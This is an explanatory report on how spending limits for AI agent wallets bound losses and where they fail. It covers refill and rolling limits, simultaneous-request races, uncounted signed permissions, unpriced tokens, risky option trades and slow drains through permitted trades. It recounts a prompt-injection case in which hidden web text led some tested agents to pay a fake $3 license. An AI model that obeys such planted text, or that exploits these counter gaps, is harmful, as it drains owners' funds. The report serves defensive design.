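Suppose the company sets B at $2,000 and r at $2,000 a day. If the budget starts full, the agent can spend $2,000 at once and another $2,000 over the next 24 hours. The total is the same $4,000 as under the fixed window, but the agent needs much longer to spend it. After an hour it could have spent at most about $2,083, so an owner who noticed quickly could still save most of the second $2,000.

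To limit spending in any 24-hour period to $2,000, the company could instead set B to $500 and r to $1,500 a day. The largest burst would then be $500. But after one $500 payment, the agent would have to wait eight hours before making another of that size, even if two invoices arrived together.

Spark, a blockchain finance project, puts refill limits on an off-chain program that moves its funds between approved contracts. Spark assumes that an attacker may completely control this program, much as Ghosh assumes about an agent. Its contracts are meant to keep the money inside the system whatever the program does, so the limits mainly restrict losses from bad trades and poor placement of funds.

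### How Zodiac Roles keeps an allowance

Zodiac Roles, the set of contracts whose conditions can restrict a swap, stores each allowance as a record of five numbers. The balance is what the agent can spend now. The refill is the amount added per interval, the period is the interval's length in seconds, and the maximum is the level at which refilling stops. The timestamp marks the last interval already added. Arbiscan, a site for inspecting the Arbitrum blockchain, displays the contract's source code, which handles a payment as follows:

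1. If the period is zero, or less than one period has passed since the timestamp, leave the balance as it is.
2. Otherwise, count the whole periods since the timestamp, ignoring any remainder.
3. If the balance is below the maximum, add one refill for each whole period, but stop at the maximum.
4. Move the timestamp forward by the same number of whole periods.
5. Refuse the payment if it exceeds the balance. Otherwise subtract it and make the call, and if the call fails, put the amount back.

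Suppose the company adds $500 to the allowance every six hours, up to a maximum of $2,000. The allowance starts full at midnight on Monday.

| Time of payment | Whole periods since timestamp | Balance after refill | Paid | Balance left | New timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 05:00 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 in four payments | $0 | Monday 00:00 |
| Monday 07:00 | 1 | $500 | $500 | $0 | Monday 06:00 |
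| Monday 17:00 | 1 | $500 | $300 | $200 | Monday 12:00 |
| Tuesday 20:00 | 5 | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 | Tuesday 18:00 |

On Monday the agent gets a refill just two hours after emptying the allowance, because each period is counted from the timestamp, not from the last payment. On Tuesday, five refills would bring the balance to $2,700, but the maximum limits it to $2,000.

With these settings, the most the agent can spend within a few minutes is $2,500, by emptying a full allowance just before a refill and then spending the refill. If the company instead refilled $2,000 once a day, the record would behave like a fixed window and allow the agent to spend $4,000 around the refill.

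The maximum can also be larger than the refill, which helps with irregular bills. If the refill is $2,000 a day and the maximum is $10,000, unspent money accumulates for several days. After a quiet week, the agent could spend $10,000 just before a refill and $2,000 just after it, for a total of $12,000 within minutes. That is six times what the company might consider its daily limit.

### Streaming limits and lifetime caps

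The caveats that MetaMask documents include a periodic limit and a streaming limit. The periodic limit uses a fixed window, and the owner chooses its start date. The agent forfeits any unspent allowance at the end of each period.

The streaming limit releases an initial amount and then more every second, up to a maximum. This maximum applies to the total ever released, not to what the agent can have available at one time, as it would with a refill limit, so unspent money keeps accumulating. Suppose the company released $2,000 at the start and $2,000 a day, and the agent normally spent $400 a day. After 20 days, the limit would have released $42,000 and the agent would have spent $8,000. If the maximum was high enough, an attacker could then take the remaining $34,000 at once. An owner who uses streaming should set the rate close to average spending, not to spending on the busiest day.

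A lifetime cap never refills, so total losses can't exceed it, however long the agent runs. The $5,000 token approval in the first section was a lifetime cap. On Tempo or in Zodiac Roles, an owner creates one by setting the period to zero. But legitimate payments also use up the cap. According to MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded*, an agent that has exhausted a periodic limit can wait for the next period, but one that has exhausted a fixed total needs a new delegation from the owner.

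A daily limit with an end date also caps the total an agent can lose. In Base's *SpendPermissionManager.sol* contract, each permission has a start and an end. An agent with a permission for $2,000 a day over 30 daily periods could lose at most $60,000. The wallet's balance also caps the total, so the company could keep $10,000 in it and have a person top it up.

The table applies each kind of limit to the company's $100,000. The refill limit holds up to $2,000, starts full, and refills at $2,000 a day.

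| Limit | Within a few minutes | Within 24 hours | Time to empty the wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per transaction | $100,000 | $100,000 | As long as 200 payments take |
| $2,000 per fixed day | $4,000 | $4,000 | 48 days |
| $2,000 per rolling day | $2,000 | $2,000 | 49 days |
| Refill limit | Just over $2,000 | $4,000 | 49 days |
| $10,000 lifetime cap | $10,000 | $10,000 | Never |

The most an agent can lose under the three daily limits differs by a factor of two over a few minutes, but hardly at all over seven weeks. A rolling window is therefore worthwhile for an owner who would notice a theft within hours, but makes almost no difference if nobody is watching.

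### Combining limits

When several limits apply, a payment must pass all of them, so the maximum loss is no higher than the lowest maximum that any of them would set alone. Ripple, which sells payment and custody services, advises owners to add rolling limits to per-transaction ones because small transactions can add up. Its example ether wallet allows 10 ETH per transaction, 50 ETH in any 24 hours and 500 ETH in total. Without the total limit, an attacker could take 50 ETH a day until the wallet was empty.

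In another Ripple example, a wallet can send 10 ETH an hour and 50 ETH a day. The hourly limit doesn't reduce the most the wallet can lose in a day, but draining 50 ETH takes at least four hours instead of a few minutes. The example wouldn't work exactly as published, because Ripple allows only one rolling limit per asset unless the owner attaches different conditions to each limit, such as particular recipients.

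Cobo lets an owner combine spending limits over rolling windows of 1 hour, 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days. Each can limit the dollar value, the amount of a token or the number of transactions. When Cobo refuses a payment, it tells the agent how much of the limit has been used and when there will be room again. This helps a legitimate agent plan, but an attacker can also use it to time the next attempt. The loss bound already includes this risk because it is calculated for an attacker who takes as much as the limits allow.

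Circle requires four caps when an owner sets transfer limits: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. No cap can be higher than the one for the next longer period, and the per-transaction cap can't be higher than the daily one. An owner can set caps globally and for individual blockchains, and the stricter value of each cap applies. An earlier version of Circle's instructions described the windows as rolling and used caps of $100, $500, $2,000 and $5,000. At those settings, an attacker could take $500 a day for four days before reaching the weekly cap, and would reach the monthly cap about two weeks after starting. The daily cap alone would allow about $15,000 in a month, three times the monthly cap.

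If the owner sets no limit, Circle caps the wallet at 100 USDC a month. Emptying the company's wallet at that rate would take more than 80 years, but the agent also couldn't pay the $1,200 invoice. GopherHole has no limits by default. Circle's default seems better for a wallet, because an owner will notice a limit that is too strict at the first refused payment, but may not notice a missing one until after a theft.

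Nested limits require more upkeep. Lido's designers considered checking both a monthly and an annual budget for the same committee, but decided to enforce only the shortest one on the blockchain and manage the larger budgets elsewhere, because keeping them consistent would have been a burden. This was workable for Lido because its payments wait 72 hours for objections. The company's agent pays immediately and nobody reviews its payments, so it needs the monthly cap more.

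### Choosing a cap

A spending cap must be high enough for normal spending, but low enough that the most the agent can lose before someone stops it is no more than the owner can tolerate. To calculate that maximum loss, the owner needs to estimate the longest time that could pass between the first bad payment and the moment someone stops the agent. This time depends on monitoring and on who can freeze the wallet.

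Suppose someone at the company checks the account every Monday and needs an hour to stop the agent, so D is seven days and an hour. Under a rolling limit of $2,000 a day, the agent could spend up to $16,000 in that time, because it covers seven full windows and part of an eighth. To keep the loss to $10,000, the company would have to lower the limit to $1,250 a day. But if the agent legitimately spends $1,800 on its busiest days, the lower limit would block some of those payments.

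The company could instead check the account every day. D would then be 25 hours, which lowers the bound to $4,000 without changing the $2,000 daily limit. Or it could add a rolling weekly limit of $5,000, if normal weeks stay below that. The agent could then lose $5,000 in the first seven days and $2,000 in the remaining hour, for a total of $7,000.

A single cap for the whole wallet may also be too crude. Spark sets separate limits for different venues, and its documentation requires each limit to reflect how much risk the project accepts at that venue. The limits must also account for an attacker who repeatedly makes the same trade at a bad price. By this reasoning, the company might set a lower limit for its exchange than for a supplier it has paid for years.

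### What a tight cap costs

The limits in the running example would interfere with the company's normal business. The $500 cap blocks payment of the $1,200 invoice, though the agent could pay it in three parts if the supplier agreed. The swap of 2,500 stablecoins exceeds even the daily limit. Counting the whole $2,500 as spending is much stricter than necessary, since the rule on minimum output limits the loss on each swap to about $25.

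Ghosh tested how often a budget that counts only losses, including ordinary trading fees and price effects, blocks legitimate transactions. In five simulated sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each, with a budget of $5,000 per session, 183 of the 200 transactions passed. The budget blocked nine, and other checks blocked the other eight. The nine budget blocks occurred in three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions, so a short trial might not have revealed the problem. Ghosh concludes that the budget should grow with trading volume or depend on expected trading costs. That would block fewer legitimate transactions, but a budget that grows with volume also gives an attacker a reason to trade more.

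Asking a person to approve a transaction instead of refusing it also reduces the number of legitimate payments a limit blocks. Cobo can hold any transfer above a threshold until the owner has reviewed it. If the threshold were $400, however, an agent that sent $399 at a time would never trigger a review. Under MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the wallet asks for the owner's approval when a transaction would take the total for the last 24 hours over the limit, so splitting a payment doesn't avoid the check. If the company's legitimate spending exceeded $2,000 on two days a month, the owner would need to approve only a few transactions a month.

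Ripple recommends starting with low limits and raising them as the owner learns what normal spending looks like. It also recommends monitoring refused transactions. Frequent refusals may mean that a limit is too low, but they can also come from a mistake in the rules or an attempt to misuse the wallet, so the owner should check what the agent was trying to pay before raising the limit.

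## What spending counters miss

The loss bounds calculated so far assume that the software counts every payment, at its full value, before it allows the next one. The companies that sell agent wallets document several cases where their counters don't do this. In some of them, an agent with a limit of $2,000 a day could lose the whole $100,000 while the counter stayed at zero.

### Payments checked at the same time

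Privy keeps running totals of what a wallet has spent and checks them against the owner's limits before it signs a request. It updates the totals only after signing, so requests that arrive together can all pass the check before any of them is counted.

Suppose the company limits its agent to $500 per transaction and $2,000 in any 24-hour period. The agent has spent $1,500 when it submits ten payments of $500 at once. For each one, the software adds $500 to the recorded $1,500, gets $2,000 and allows the payment. The agent has now spent $6,500.

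In general, let C be the rolling limit, c the cap per transaction and n the largest number of payments that can be between the check and the update at one time. When a payment passes, the recorded total plus that payment is at most C. The other n − 1 payments can add at most c each, so the agent can spend up to

C + (n − 1) × c.

Privy describes these limits as a way to prevent disasters, such as a runaway script, rather than as strict real-time enforcement. It recommends lower caps per transaction and a limit on how fast the owner's application sends requests. With a $50 cap, ten simultaneous payments could bring the total to at most $2,450. If the application sent each request only after the previous one had finished, the agent could not exceed $2,000. Queuing requests this way suits the company better, since a $50 cap would block most invoices. But the queue has to run outside the agent,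 because an attacker who controls the agent also controls how many requests it makes.

MetaMask also adds a transaction to its 24-hour total only after submitting it, so the wallet could have the same problem if it handles several transactions at once.

The alternative is to set the money aside before signing. AgentCore payments, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lets agents pay for data and other online services within a budget. AWS's *Technical deep dive* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car in parallel from one budget. The service handles each payment in three steps:

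1. Deduct the amount from the remaining budget, in a single operation that no other request can interrupt.
2. Process the payment through the wallet provider.
3. Make the deduction permanent if the payment succeeded, or restore the amount if it failed.

With a $10 budget and three $4 requests, the first two would leave $2 and the third would fail, even if all three arrived together. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* states that if signing fails after the deduction, the payment does not count against the budget. Zodiac Roles also deducts before paying, but on the blockchain, where the network executes transactions one after another, so two payments can't use the same remaining allowance.

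Software that reserves money for a payment also needs a rule for when nobody knows whether the payment succeeded. Suppose the connection to the signing service breaks during a $500 payment. If the software returns the $500 to the budget but the payment did go out, the agent can spend that money twice. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, would deduct a payment from the budget whenever it may have gone through. The agent might then lose some of its budget to a payment that never happened, but total losses would stay within the limit.

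Prices that are unknown in advance need similar treatment. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes an option in which the agent agrees to a maximum price and the seller charges for actual use at the end. To keep spending within the budget, the software must reserve the maximum until the final charge arrives. With a $10 budget and a maximum of $3 per call, the agent could have only three calls open at once, even if each ended up costing $0.40.

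### Limits that apply more than once

A spending counter can work correctly and still cover less than the owner assumes. Privy, for example, lets owners keep a separate total for each recipient. In its example, a wallet can send each address up to 1,000 OUSD, a dollar stablecoin, in any 24-hour period. The wallet could therefore send 500 to one address and 800 to another on the same day, for a total of 1,300.

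If the company combined this rule with its list of three suppliers, the agent could lose up to $3,000 in a day. Without the list, the rule would set no overall limit, because a thief can keep creating new addresses. Payments of $1,000 to 100 new addresses would empty the account. Adding a second total that covers all recipients would fix this. Privy also lets several policies share one total, which helps when several agents spend from the same wallet.

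Ripple applies each policy to one wallet and one asset. An owner with ten wallets needs ten policies, and if each allows $2,000 a day, the wallets together can lose $20,000 a day. A company with one wallet on Ethereum and another on Arbitrum also needs separate policies, even if both wallets hold the same asset. To limit the total across ten wallets to $2,000 a day, the owner would have to divide it among them, at $200 each, which may leave a busy wallet short while others are idle. Forgetting a policy is less dangerous, since a wallet cannot send an asset that has no policy.

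A more specific policy can also override a general one. If a transaction meets the conditions attached to a Ripple policy, such as being started by a particular credential, the engine does not apply any policies without conditions, including rolling limits and lifetime caps. Suppose the company has a general limit of $2,000 per rolling day and adds a cap of $500 per transaction for the agent's credential. Only the $500 cap now applies to the agent, so it can empty the account in 200 payments. To prevent this, the company has to create a second rolling limit with the same condition as the cap.

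In AgentCore payments, each budget applies to a single session, which also has an expiry time. AWS's *Create a payment session* gives an example with a $100 budget and a 60-minute expiry time. If the company's software opened a new session like this every hour, the agent could spend $2,400 a day. The budget is optional, and a session without one has only the time limit. AWS offers a setting that creates or reuses sessions automatically with a default spending limit, which saves work but makes it easier to lose track of how many sessions have been opened. An owner who wants a daily limit needs to restrict the number of sessions or put only a day's money in the wallet.

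Agents that hire other agents can multiply a budget in the same way. If an agent with $2,000 authorized each of four helpers to spend $2,000, the helpers could spend $8,000 together. The IETF draft would deduct each helper's budget from the first agent's balance, so the four budgets could never total more than $2,000. This works only if one system keeps all the balances.

### Permissions, fees and other omissions

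An agent can also sign a message that permits someone else to take the money. MetaMask does not count signed permissions, such as those used by Permit2, in its outflow total. Permit2 is a contract that can move an account's tokens using a signed message if the account has already approved Permit2. If the company's wallet had given Permit2 unlimited approval, the agent could sign a permission for the full $100,000. The outflow total would stay at zero, so the wallet would not prompt the owner for approval.

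Cobo's *Pact policies and completion conditions* describes a partial remedy. Cobo has no running total for the amounts in signed messages, but it can limit the number of signing requests in a period. A separate rule can check each message's spender, token and amount. If the company allowed ten permissions a day of at most $100 each, the agent could authorize at most $1,000 in spending a day. Someone who collected the messages for five days could still take $5,000 at once if the permissions had not expired, so the company should also require short expiry times.

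Privy's counters depend on the owner choosing the right field in the calldata. If a request lacks that field, the software counts the request as zero. For example, a counter that adds up the amounts in calls to "transfer" adds nothing for a call to "approve". An agent that had spent $500 could approve a spender for $100,000, and the software would still compare $500 with a $2,000 limit. The approval would go through unless another rule blocked it.

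Privy advises owners to count transfers and approvals separately. But two counters with a limit of $2,000 each would let the agent lose $4,000, so to keep the total at $2,000 the company would need to split that amount, for instance into $1,500 for transfers and $500 for approvals.

Other requests fail safely, such as when a smart-contract wallet bundles several calls into one request. Privy's counters can't process the bundle, so no rule that depends on a counter can allow it. If an owner deletes a counter, any condition that refers to it becomes false. A rule that allows payments while the total is below $2,000 would then stop allowing them, but a rule that denies payments once the total is above $2,000 would no longer block any. It is therefore safer to write the limit as a condition for allowing payments.

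Some counters cover only certain assets. The caps in Circle's agent wallets apply only to USDC and EURC. If the company's agent had bought 8 WETH at $2,500 each, it could transfer all $20,000 worth without using any of its spending limit, though the address lists might still block the transfer.

Ripple excludes network fees from its limits. A thousand small transfers with a $0.50 fee each would cost $500 in fees, none of which would count toward a limit. On Ethereum, the wallet pays fees in ether, so keeping little ether in it reduces the possible loss. Asset sweeps, which automatically move funds out of a wallet, also bypass Ripple's policies. Only owners and administrators can configure sweeps. A company that relies on spending limits should check the sweep settings separately.

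MetaMask estimates each transaction's outflow by simulating it, and warns that the resulting total can be imprecise when transactions don't go through its own servers. For transactions it can't simulate, it advises owners to use allowlists instead, which don't need an estimate of the amount.

### Missing prices and inflated totals

A dollar limit needs a price for every token. Cobo converts amounts at current market prices, but if no price is available for a token, it skips the dollar limit and lets the operation proceed. Suppose the company's wallet also held 40,000 units of a small token that traded at $0.50 but had no price feed. The agent could send all $20,000 worth in one transaction despite a $500 cap.

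For such tokens, Cobo recommends limits in units of the token. A cap of 1,000 units would allow $500 at the current price of $0.50, but $5,000 if the price rose to $5. An owner can set both a dollar limit and a unit limit, so that the unit limit still applies when the price feed fails. For a stablecoin, adding the unit limit has no drawback, since the price should hardly move. Refusing every operation without a price would be safer still, but a broken price feed would then stop legitimate payments too.

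Counters can also record more than the agent has spent. In MetaMask's example, an agent swaps 10 USDC for ether and later swaps the ether for DAI. The counter rises by $20, but the wallet still holds about $10 and has lost only fees and slippage.

When a wallet trades often, a counter can greatly overstate its spending, which can weaken protection by pushing the owner towards a higher limit. If the company's agent swapped $1,000 into ether and back five times in a day, the counter would total about $10,000, although the ten trades would cost only about $30 at a fee of 0.3% per swap. The company would have to approve many ordinary trades by hand or raise the limit to $10,000. But the limit also covers transfers, so with the higher limit a misled agent could send $10,000 to a stranger.

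Separate limits for swaps and transfers avoid this. Cobo has different policy types for the two, so the company could allow ten swaps a day of at most $1,000 each and limit transfers to $2,000. The rule for swaps would have to read the amount from the calldata, because the token-amount limit for contract calls covers only the blockchain's own currency, such as ether.

Circle counts an approval against the spending limit at its full amount when the agent grants it, and doesn't count the swap that later uses it. An agent that approves 10,000 USDC and swaps 2,500 has used $10,000 of its limit, so Circle advises approving only what each spender needs. Counting the full approval seems right for bounding losses, since the spender could take the whole $10,000. But the spender can take it on a later day, so a daily limit caps how much the agent approves each day, not how much leaves the wallet. Under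 a $500 daily limit, an agent could approve a different spender for $500 on each of five days, and the five spenders could then take $2,500 within minutes.

### Trades that can lose more than they cost

All these counters measure money or permissions that the agent gives away. Some trades instead create an obligation to pay later, and may bring in money on the day they are made. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) examines this problem in agents that trade stock options through brokers.

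A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. The seller receives a payment and must buy the shares if the buyer decides to sell. In the study's example, an agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95 as protection. Together, the two parts, or legs, bring in a net $1 per share, or $100 in total.

If the share price falls to zero, the agent has to buy 100 shares at $100, but it can sell them at $95. After subtracting the $1 per share it received, it loses $4 per share, or $400 in total. Without the protective leg, it pays $100 per share for worthless stock and loses $9,900. The table shows the result at several share prices on the final day.

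| Share price | With the protective leg | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | Gain of $100 | Gain of $100 |
| $97 | Loss of $200 | Loss of $200 |
| $90 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $900 |
| $0 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $9,900 |

Wang and Saxena assume the agent receives the same $1 payment with or without the second, protective put. In practice, it would receive slightly more without that put because it wouldn't have to pay for it, so the largest loss would be slightly below $9,900.

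A cap on order size can't distinguish the two trades, because in both the agent sells one contract on 100 shares. A cap on spending can't either, because both trades bring in money at the start. If the company allowed orders of up to ten contracts, dropping the protective leg would raise the possible loss from $4,000 to $99,000 without breaking that limit.

An attacker could cause this without saying anything false. Text describing the protective leg as a cost that rarely pays off would usually be correct, and the agent would still be making the same bet on the direction of the share price. Someone reviewing the order might see nothing wrong with a routine sale that brings in a payment.

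Selling a call, which gives the buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price, is riskier still. If the seller doesn't own the shares, the possible loss is unlimited, because the share price can rise indefinitely. The loss can also exceed the account balance, leaving the seller in debt to the broker. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that sold uncovered options on natural gas. In 2018, after the price jumped by 18%, it told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe more.

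The study scored 26 systems, of which 22 could place orders. Thirteen could reach a loss with no upper limit, including four that capped order size. Only four of the 22 calculated an order's largest possible loss and enforced a limit on it. The broker Webull's published code contained checks on order value and quantity, but the code that validates option orders never used them. Wang and Saxena based their scores on code and documentation rather than attacks on running agents, and they found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent.

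Brokers can forbid uncovered options, as Alpaca does. This prevents unlimited losses, but the agent can still sell a put if the account holds enough cash to buy the shares. The cash guarantees the agent can pay, but the most it can lose on the example contract is still $9,900.

Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that the broker calculate the largest possible loss before it accepts an order, both for the whole order and for each leg. The calculation for each leg matters because the agent would be left with an uncovered put if only the sale went through. Taken literally, though, a $1,000 limit on each leg would also block the protected trade, because its first leg alone could lose $9,900. One system in the study avoids this problem by submitting both legs as a single order. The broker would still need to repeat the calculation whenever the agent closes part of a position, because selling the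 protective put a week later leaves the same $9,900 at risk.

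## How permitted transactions add up to a loss

Suppose the company has fixed all of these problems, so that its lists contain only the right addresses, its counters record every payment at full value, and its agent doesn't trade options. The agent can still lose the company's money a little at a time through transactions that every rule allows.

### Why repetition gets past a rule without memory

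If a rule without memory, such as Coinbase's dollar limit on single transactions, accepts a transaction that loses e dollars, it will also accept the next identical one, since nothing it checks has changed. After n transactions, the loss is

n × e.

The loss stops growing only when the money runs out or a cumulative limit blocks a payment. A smaller e only increases the number of transactions needed to drain the funds. The company's $100,000 would run out after 4,000 losses of $25 or about 33,000 losses of $3. The owner can't reduce e to zero, because a payment for nothing looks the same on the blockchain as a payment for something useful.

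Zhang and colleagues also conclude in their survey that because authorization checks transactions one at a time, a sequence of valid ones can exceed what the owner intended through repetition, splitting or timing. Several colluding agents could also divide the activity so that each stays within its own rules. The survey applies this criticism to every kind of policy, including a category it defines as covering cumulative spending limits. That goes too far, because a lifetime cap does stop the loss. The criticism does apply to daily limits, which only slow the loss, since a rule that allows a loss of $2,000 today will allow another tomorrow.

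Without a cumulative limit, an agent can lose its wallet's entire balance, which may be more than it usually needs. According to *AgentBank* (2026), agents spend in bursts, so owners have to fund each wallet for its busiest moment. *AgentBank* proposes that agents draw on shared funds instead, and calculates that this would reduce idle money by 52–77% compared with separate wallets. A shared pool would reduce what one misled agent can lose only if it also limited how much each agent could draw.

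Wang's protocol includes a simpler safeguard, a minimum balance, under which the policy engine rejects any transaction that would leave less than a set amount in the wallet. If the wallet held $100,000 and the company set the minimum at $80,000, the agent could lose at most $20,000, no matter how many small transactions it made. The rule needs no payment history because the balance already reflects past losses. But legitimate payments also use up the $20,000, and every new deposit increases the amount the agent can lose.

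### Small payments to strangers

Criminals have already built websites to get small payments from agents. The security company Zscaler describes one in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The site posed as documentation for a software library and hid text outside the visible part of the page, where programs would still read it. The text presented a $3.00 developer license as the way to clear an error, and the page included code for sending about 0.0012 ether to a fixed address. In return, the buyer received a fake license key.

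Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten software projects that linked to similar pages. Some of those pages contained requests for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses, according to SC Media.

To test the attack, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and ran it with 26 language models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money, and Zscaler deliberately set no spending limits. The test therefore measured whether the models would pay a small fee, but not whether a small request can get past a limit that would block a larger one.

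Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen amounts of $1 to $5 on purpose, because such amounts might not trigger fraud alerts or make users suspicious and would fall well within an agent's typical spending limits. His suspicion is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the page made the same offer to human developers, who would pay $3 more readily than $300.

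The evidence doesn't show that the scheme worked, either. The attacker's address had received payments, but they were larger than the requested amount, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks.

Small thefts from many payment cards can add up to a large loss. In *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), the US agency alleged that a group had charged more than $10 million to over 1.3 million cards since 2006, usually charging each card only once, for between 20 cents and $10. The agency had received just over 1,000 complaints, or about one for every 1,300 cards. According to the FTC, most cardholders either didn't notice the charge or didn't dispute it because it was so small.

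A spending limit on each card would have made no difference, because nobody lost more than a few dollars. An agent's owner could lose much more, because the same wallet may pay strangers hundreds of times a day. Under the company's limit of $2,000 a day, the agent could buy 666 fake licenses a day at $3 each.

A list of approved recipients prevents this kind of drain. If the agent has to pay recipients not on the list, the owner can set a separate, much lower limit on their combined total. With a limit of $5 per payment and $20 a day, the agent could lose about $7,300 in a year. Many companies could tolerate that loss, but the daily amount is small enough that nobody may investigate it.

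### Excessive payments to approved payees

A list of approved recipients doesn't stop the agent from paying one of them too much or too often. That requires a limit on the total paid to each recipient over a period such as a month, because a limit on single payments doesn't restrict how many the agent can make.

Ghosh's system shows how overpayments can escape even a budget for cumulative losses. In the experiments, one approved payee had a cap of $20,000 and another had a cap of $10,000. As Ghosh defines the policy, these caps seem to apply to each batch of calls, not to a running total. The system then calculates the loss from a batch as

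loss = fall in the wallet's value − payments to approved payees.

A payment of $20,000 to the first payee lowers the wallet's value by $20,000, but the formula subtracts the same amount, so the loss counts as zero. This makes sense for real bills, which would otherwise use up the loss budget. But five such payments would also count as zero loss, even if the company owed nothing. An owner who uses a loss budget therefore still needs a limit on payments to payees.

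Such a limit permits more than the company normally owes. Suppose a supplier sends five invoices of $1,200 in a typical month, or $6,000 in total, and the company sets a monthly limit of $8,000 to allow for busier months. The agent could pay every real invoice and still send the supplier an extra $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. The agent could lose the full $8,000 in one month by paying false invoices instead of real ones, but the supplier would probably complain about not being paid.

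The company could lower the limit to $6,500, but then the agent couldn't pay a sixth invoice in a busy month. No limit would catch a supplier that added $60 to each invoice. Detecting that overcharge requires comparing the invoice with the order or the contract, which a signing service could do but a smart-contract wallet could not.

### Poor trades on an approved exchange

Trading can drain a wallet without sending anything to an unapproved address. Suppose the agent sells $2,500 in stablecoins for ether worth $2,455. The exchange and both assets are approved, and the ether goes to the company's wallet. But the wallet is now worth $45 less, and whoever took the other side of the trade has gained from the bad price.

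Crypto exchanges let owners give an agent permission to trade but not to withdraw. The exchange Bitfinex, in *AI Trading Agents*, calls this an important first step that solves only part of the problem, because an agent can still lose money through bad trades. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads can cause such losses without permission to withdraw.

The control that applies here is a limit on the price of each trade, such as the minimum output in the company's swap rule. It limits the loss on one trade but not the number of trades. If an agent trades its whole balance B and loses a share s each time, then after n trades it has

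B × (1 − s)ⁿ.

If each trade loses 1.8%, about what each swap lost in Ghosh's slow-drain test, 25 trades leave about 63.5% of the balance (0.982²⁵). The company's $100,000 would shrink to about $63,500. The total loss is 36.5%, rather than 45% (25 × 1.8%), because each trade involves a smaller balance than the one before.

| Loss per trade | Left after 25 trades | Left after 100 trades |
|---|---|---|
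| 0.3% | $92,800 | $74,000 |
| 1% | $77,800 | $36,600 |
| 1.8% | $63,500 | $16,300 |
| 3% | $46,700 | $4,800 |

The first row shows the loss from fees alone in the Uniswap pool that the company uses. Even if every trade were made at a perfect price, these fees would cost the company a quarter of its money after 100 rounds. The second row shows the largest loss that the company's minimum-output rule allows while the reference price is correct. A tolerance of 1% is strict for a single purchase, but not for a long series of trades.

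Some rules permit a fixed loss on top of a percentage. Ghosh's policy allows a loss of 3% of the amount traded plus $25, so that ordinary costs don't block small transactions. The $25 hardly matters on a $100,000 trade, but it raises the permitted loss on a $100 trade from $3 to $28. This policy is safe only because a separate budget limits the total.

### When every trade counts toward a daily cap

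The total loss from trading equals the percentage lost per trade multiplied by the volume traded. In the example of 25 trades, the agent trades about $2.03 million, although the wallet never holds more than $100,000. A 1.8% loss on that volume is $36,500. Without a limit on trading volume, the agent could lose that much within minutes.

If every trade counts in full toward the company's limit of $2,000 a day, the agent can lose at most 1.8% of that, or $36 a day, and would need 1,014 days to lose the same $36,500. The same limit would let the agent send all $100,000 to a thief in 50 days. A cap on outflows therefore protects much better against bad trades than against bad transfers.

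How much a spending cap limits losses depends on which trades it counts. Circle's caps cover only USDC and EURC, so they count a purchase of ether but not its sale. An agent could buy $2,000 of ether and sell it the same day, losing 1.8% on each trade, or about $71 in total.

Trades between two other tokens would not count toward the daily limit. If the agent held $20,000 in ether, it could make 25 trades, moving the whole amount back and forth between ether and another approved token. At a loss of 1.8% per trade, it would lose about $7,300. An owner whose agent holds several tokens needs a counter that covers all of them.

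Strict counting also restricts honest trading. A company that wants to buy $50,000 of ether in a day has to set the limit to at least $50,000. At 1.8%, a $50,000 limit allows a trading loss of $900 a day. Needing such a high limit for trading is another reason to limit transfers separately.

### Why one bad trade looks normal

Rejecting every trade that loses money would block almost all honest trades too, because even an honest trader loses a little on almost every trade, and the amount varies. Enzyme's *Risks & Nuances*, a guide from a platform for blockchain investment funds, describes two causes. The exchange's price may differ from the reference price, especially in a large trade, and the price may change between when the trader sends a transaction and when the network executes it. Enzyme's app accepts slippage of up to 3% by default and warns that a lower setting may cause trades to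 fail.

Larger trades lose a larger share of their value because of how a simple exchange pool sets its price. The pool holds two tokens and keeps the product of the two amounts constant, apart from fees. If it holds x dollars in stablecoins and a trader adds d dollars, the trader loses a share d / (x + d) compared with the starting price. In a pool with $1 million in stablecoins and a 0.3% fee, an honest purchase of $2,500 costs about 0.55%, and one of $20,000 costs about 2.25%. A loss of 1.8% could therefore indicate theft or be the normal cost of a fairly large order.

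Ghosh's results show the same overlap between honest trades and attacks. Large honest swaps that passed the checks cost between 1.1% and 1.9%. Three other honest swaps, of about $100,000 to $117,000 each, cost between 2.2% and 2.6%, more than the 1.8% in the slow-drain test. Ghosh's system refused those three because it allowed for errors in the reference price, but it accepted most of the trades in the drain. Ghosh acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish an attack that stays within the policy from an unlucky trade. A stricter threshold would refuse more honest trades, and an attacker could respond by taking less each time.

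A series of trades provides much more information than a single trade. Suppose losses on honest trades are normally distributed, with an average of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. About one honest trade in nine would then lose 1.8% or more, so a single loss of that size is weak evidence of dishonesty. If the trades are independent, the average loss over 25 of them has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. An average loss of 1.8% is then six standard deviations above the honest average, which would almost never happen by chance. Trades made close together are not fully independent, so the evidence would be weaker, but still far stronger than from one trade.

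Financial regulators already judge some trades together as well as individually. Under a US rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, a broker who recommends a series of trades to an ordinary customer must have reason to believe that the series isn't excessive, even if each trade would be in the customer's interest by itself. *Reg BI and Form CRS*, from the brokerage regulator FINRA, lists high costs relative to the account's value and high turnover as signs of excessive trading. The agent in the example would stand out on both measures, since it traded about 20 times its starting balance and lost 36.5% of that balance.

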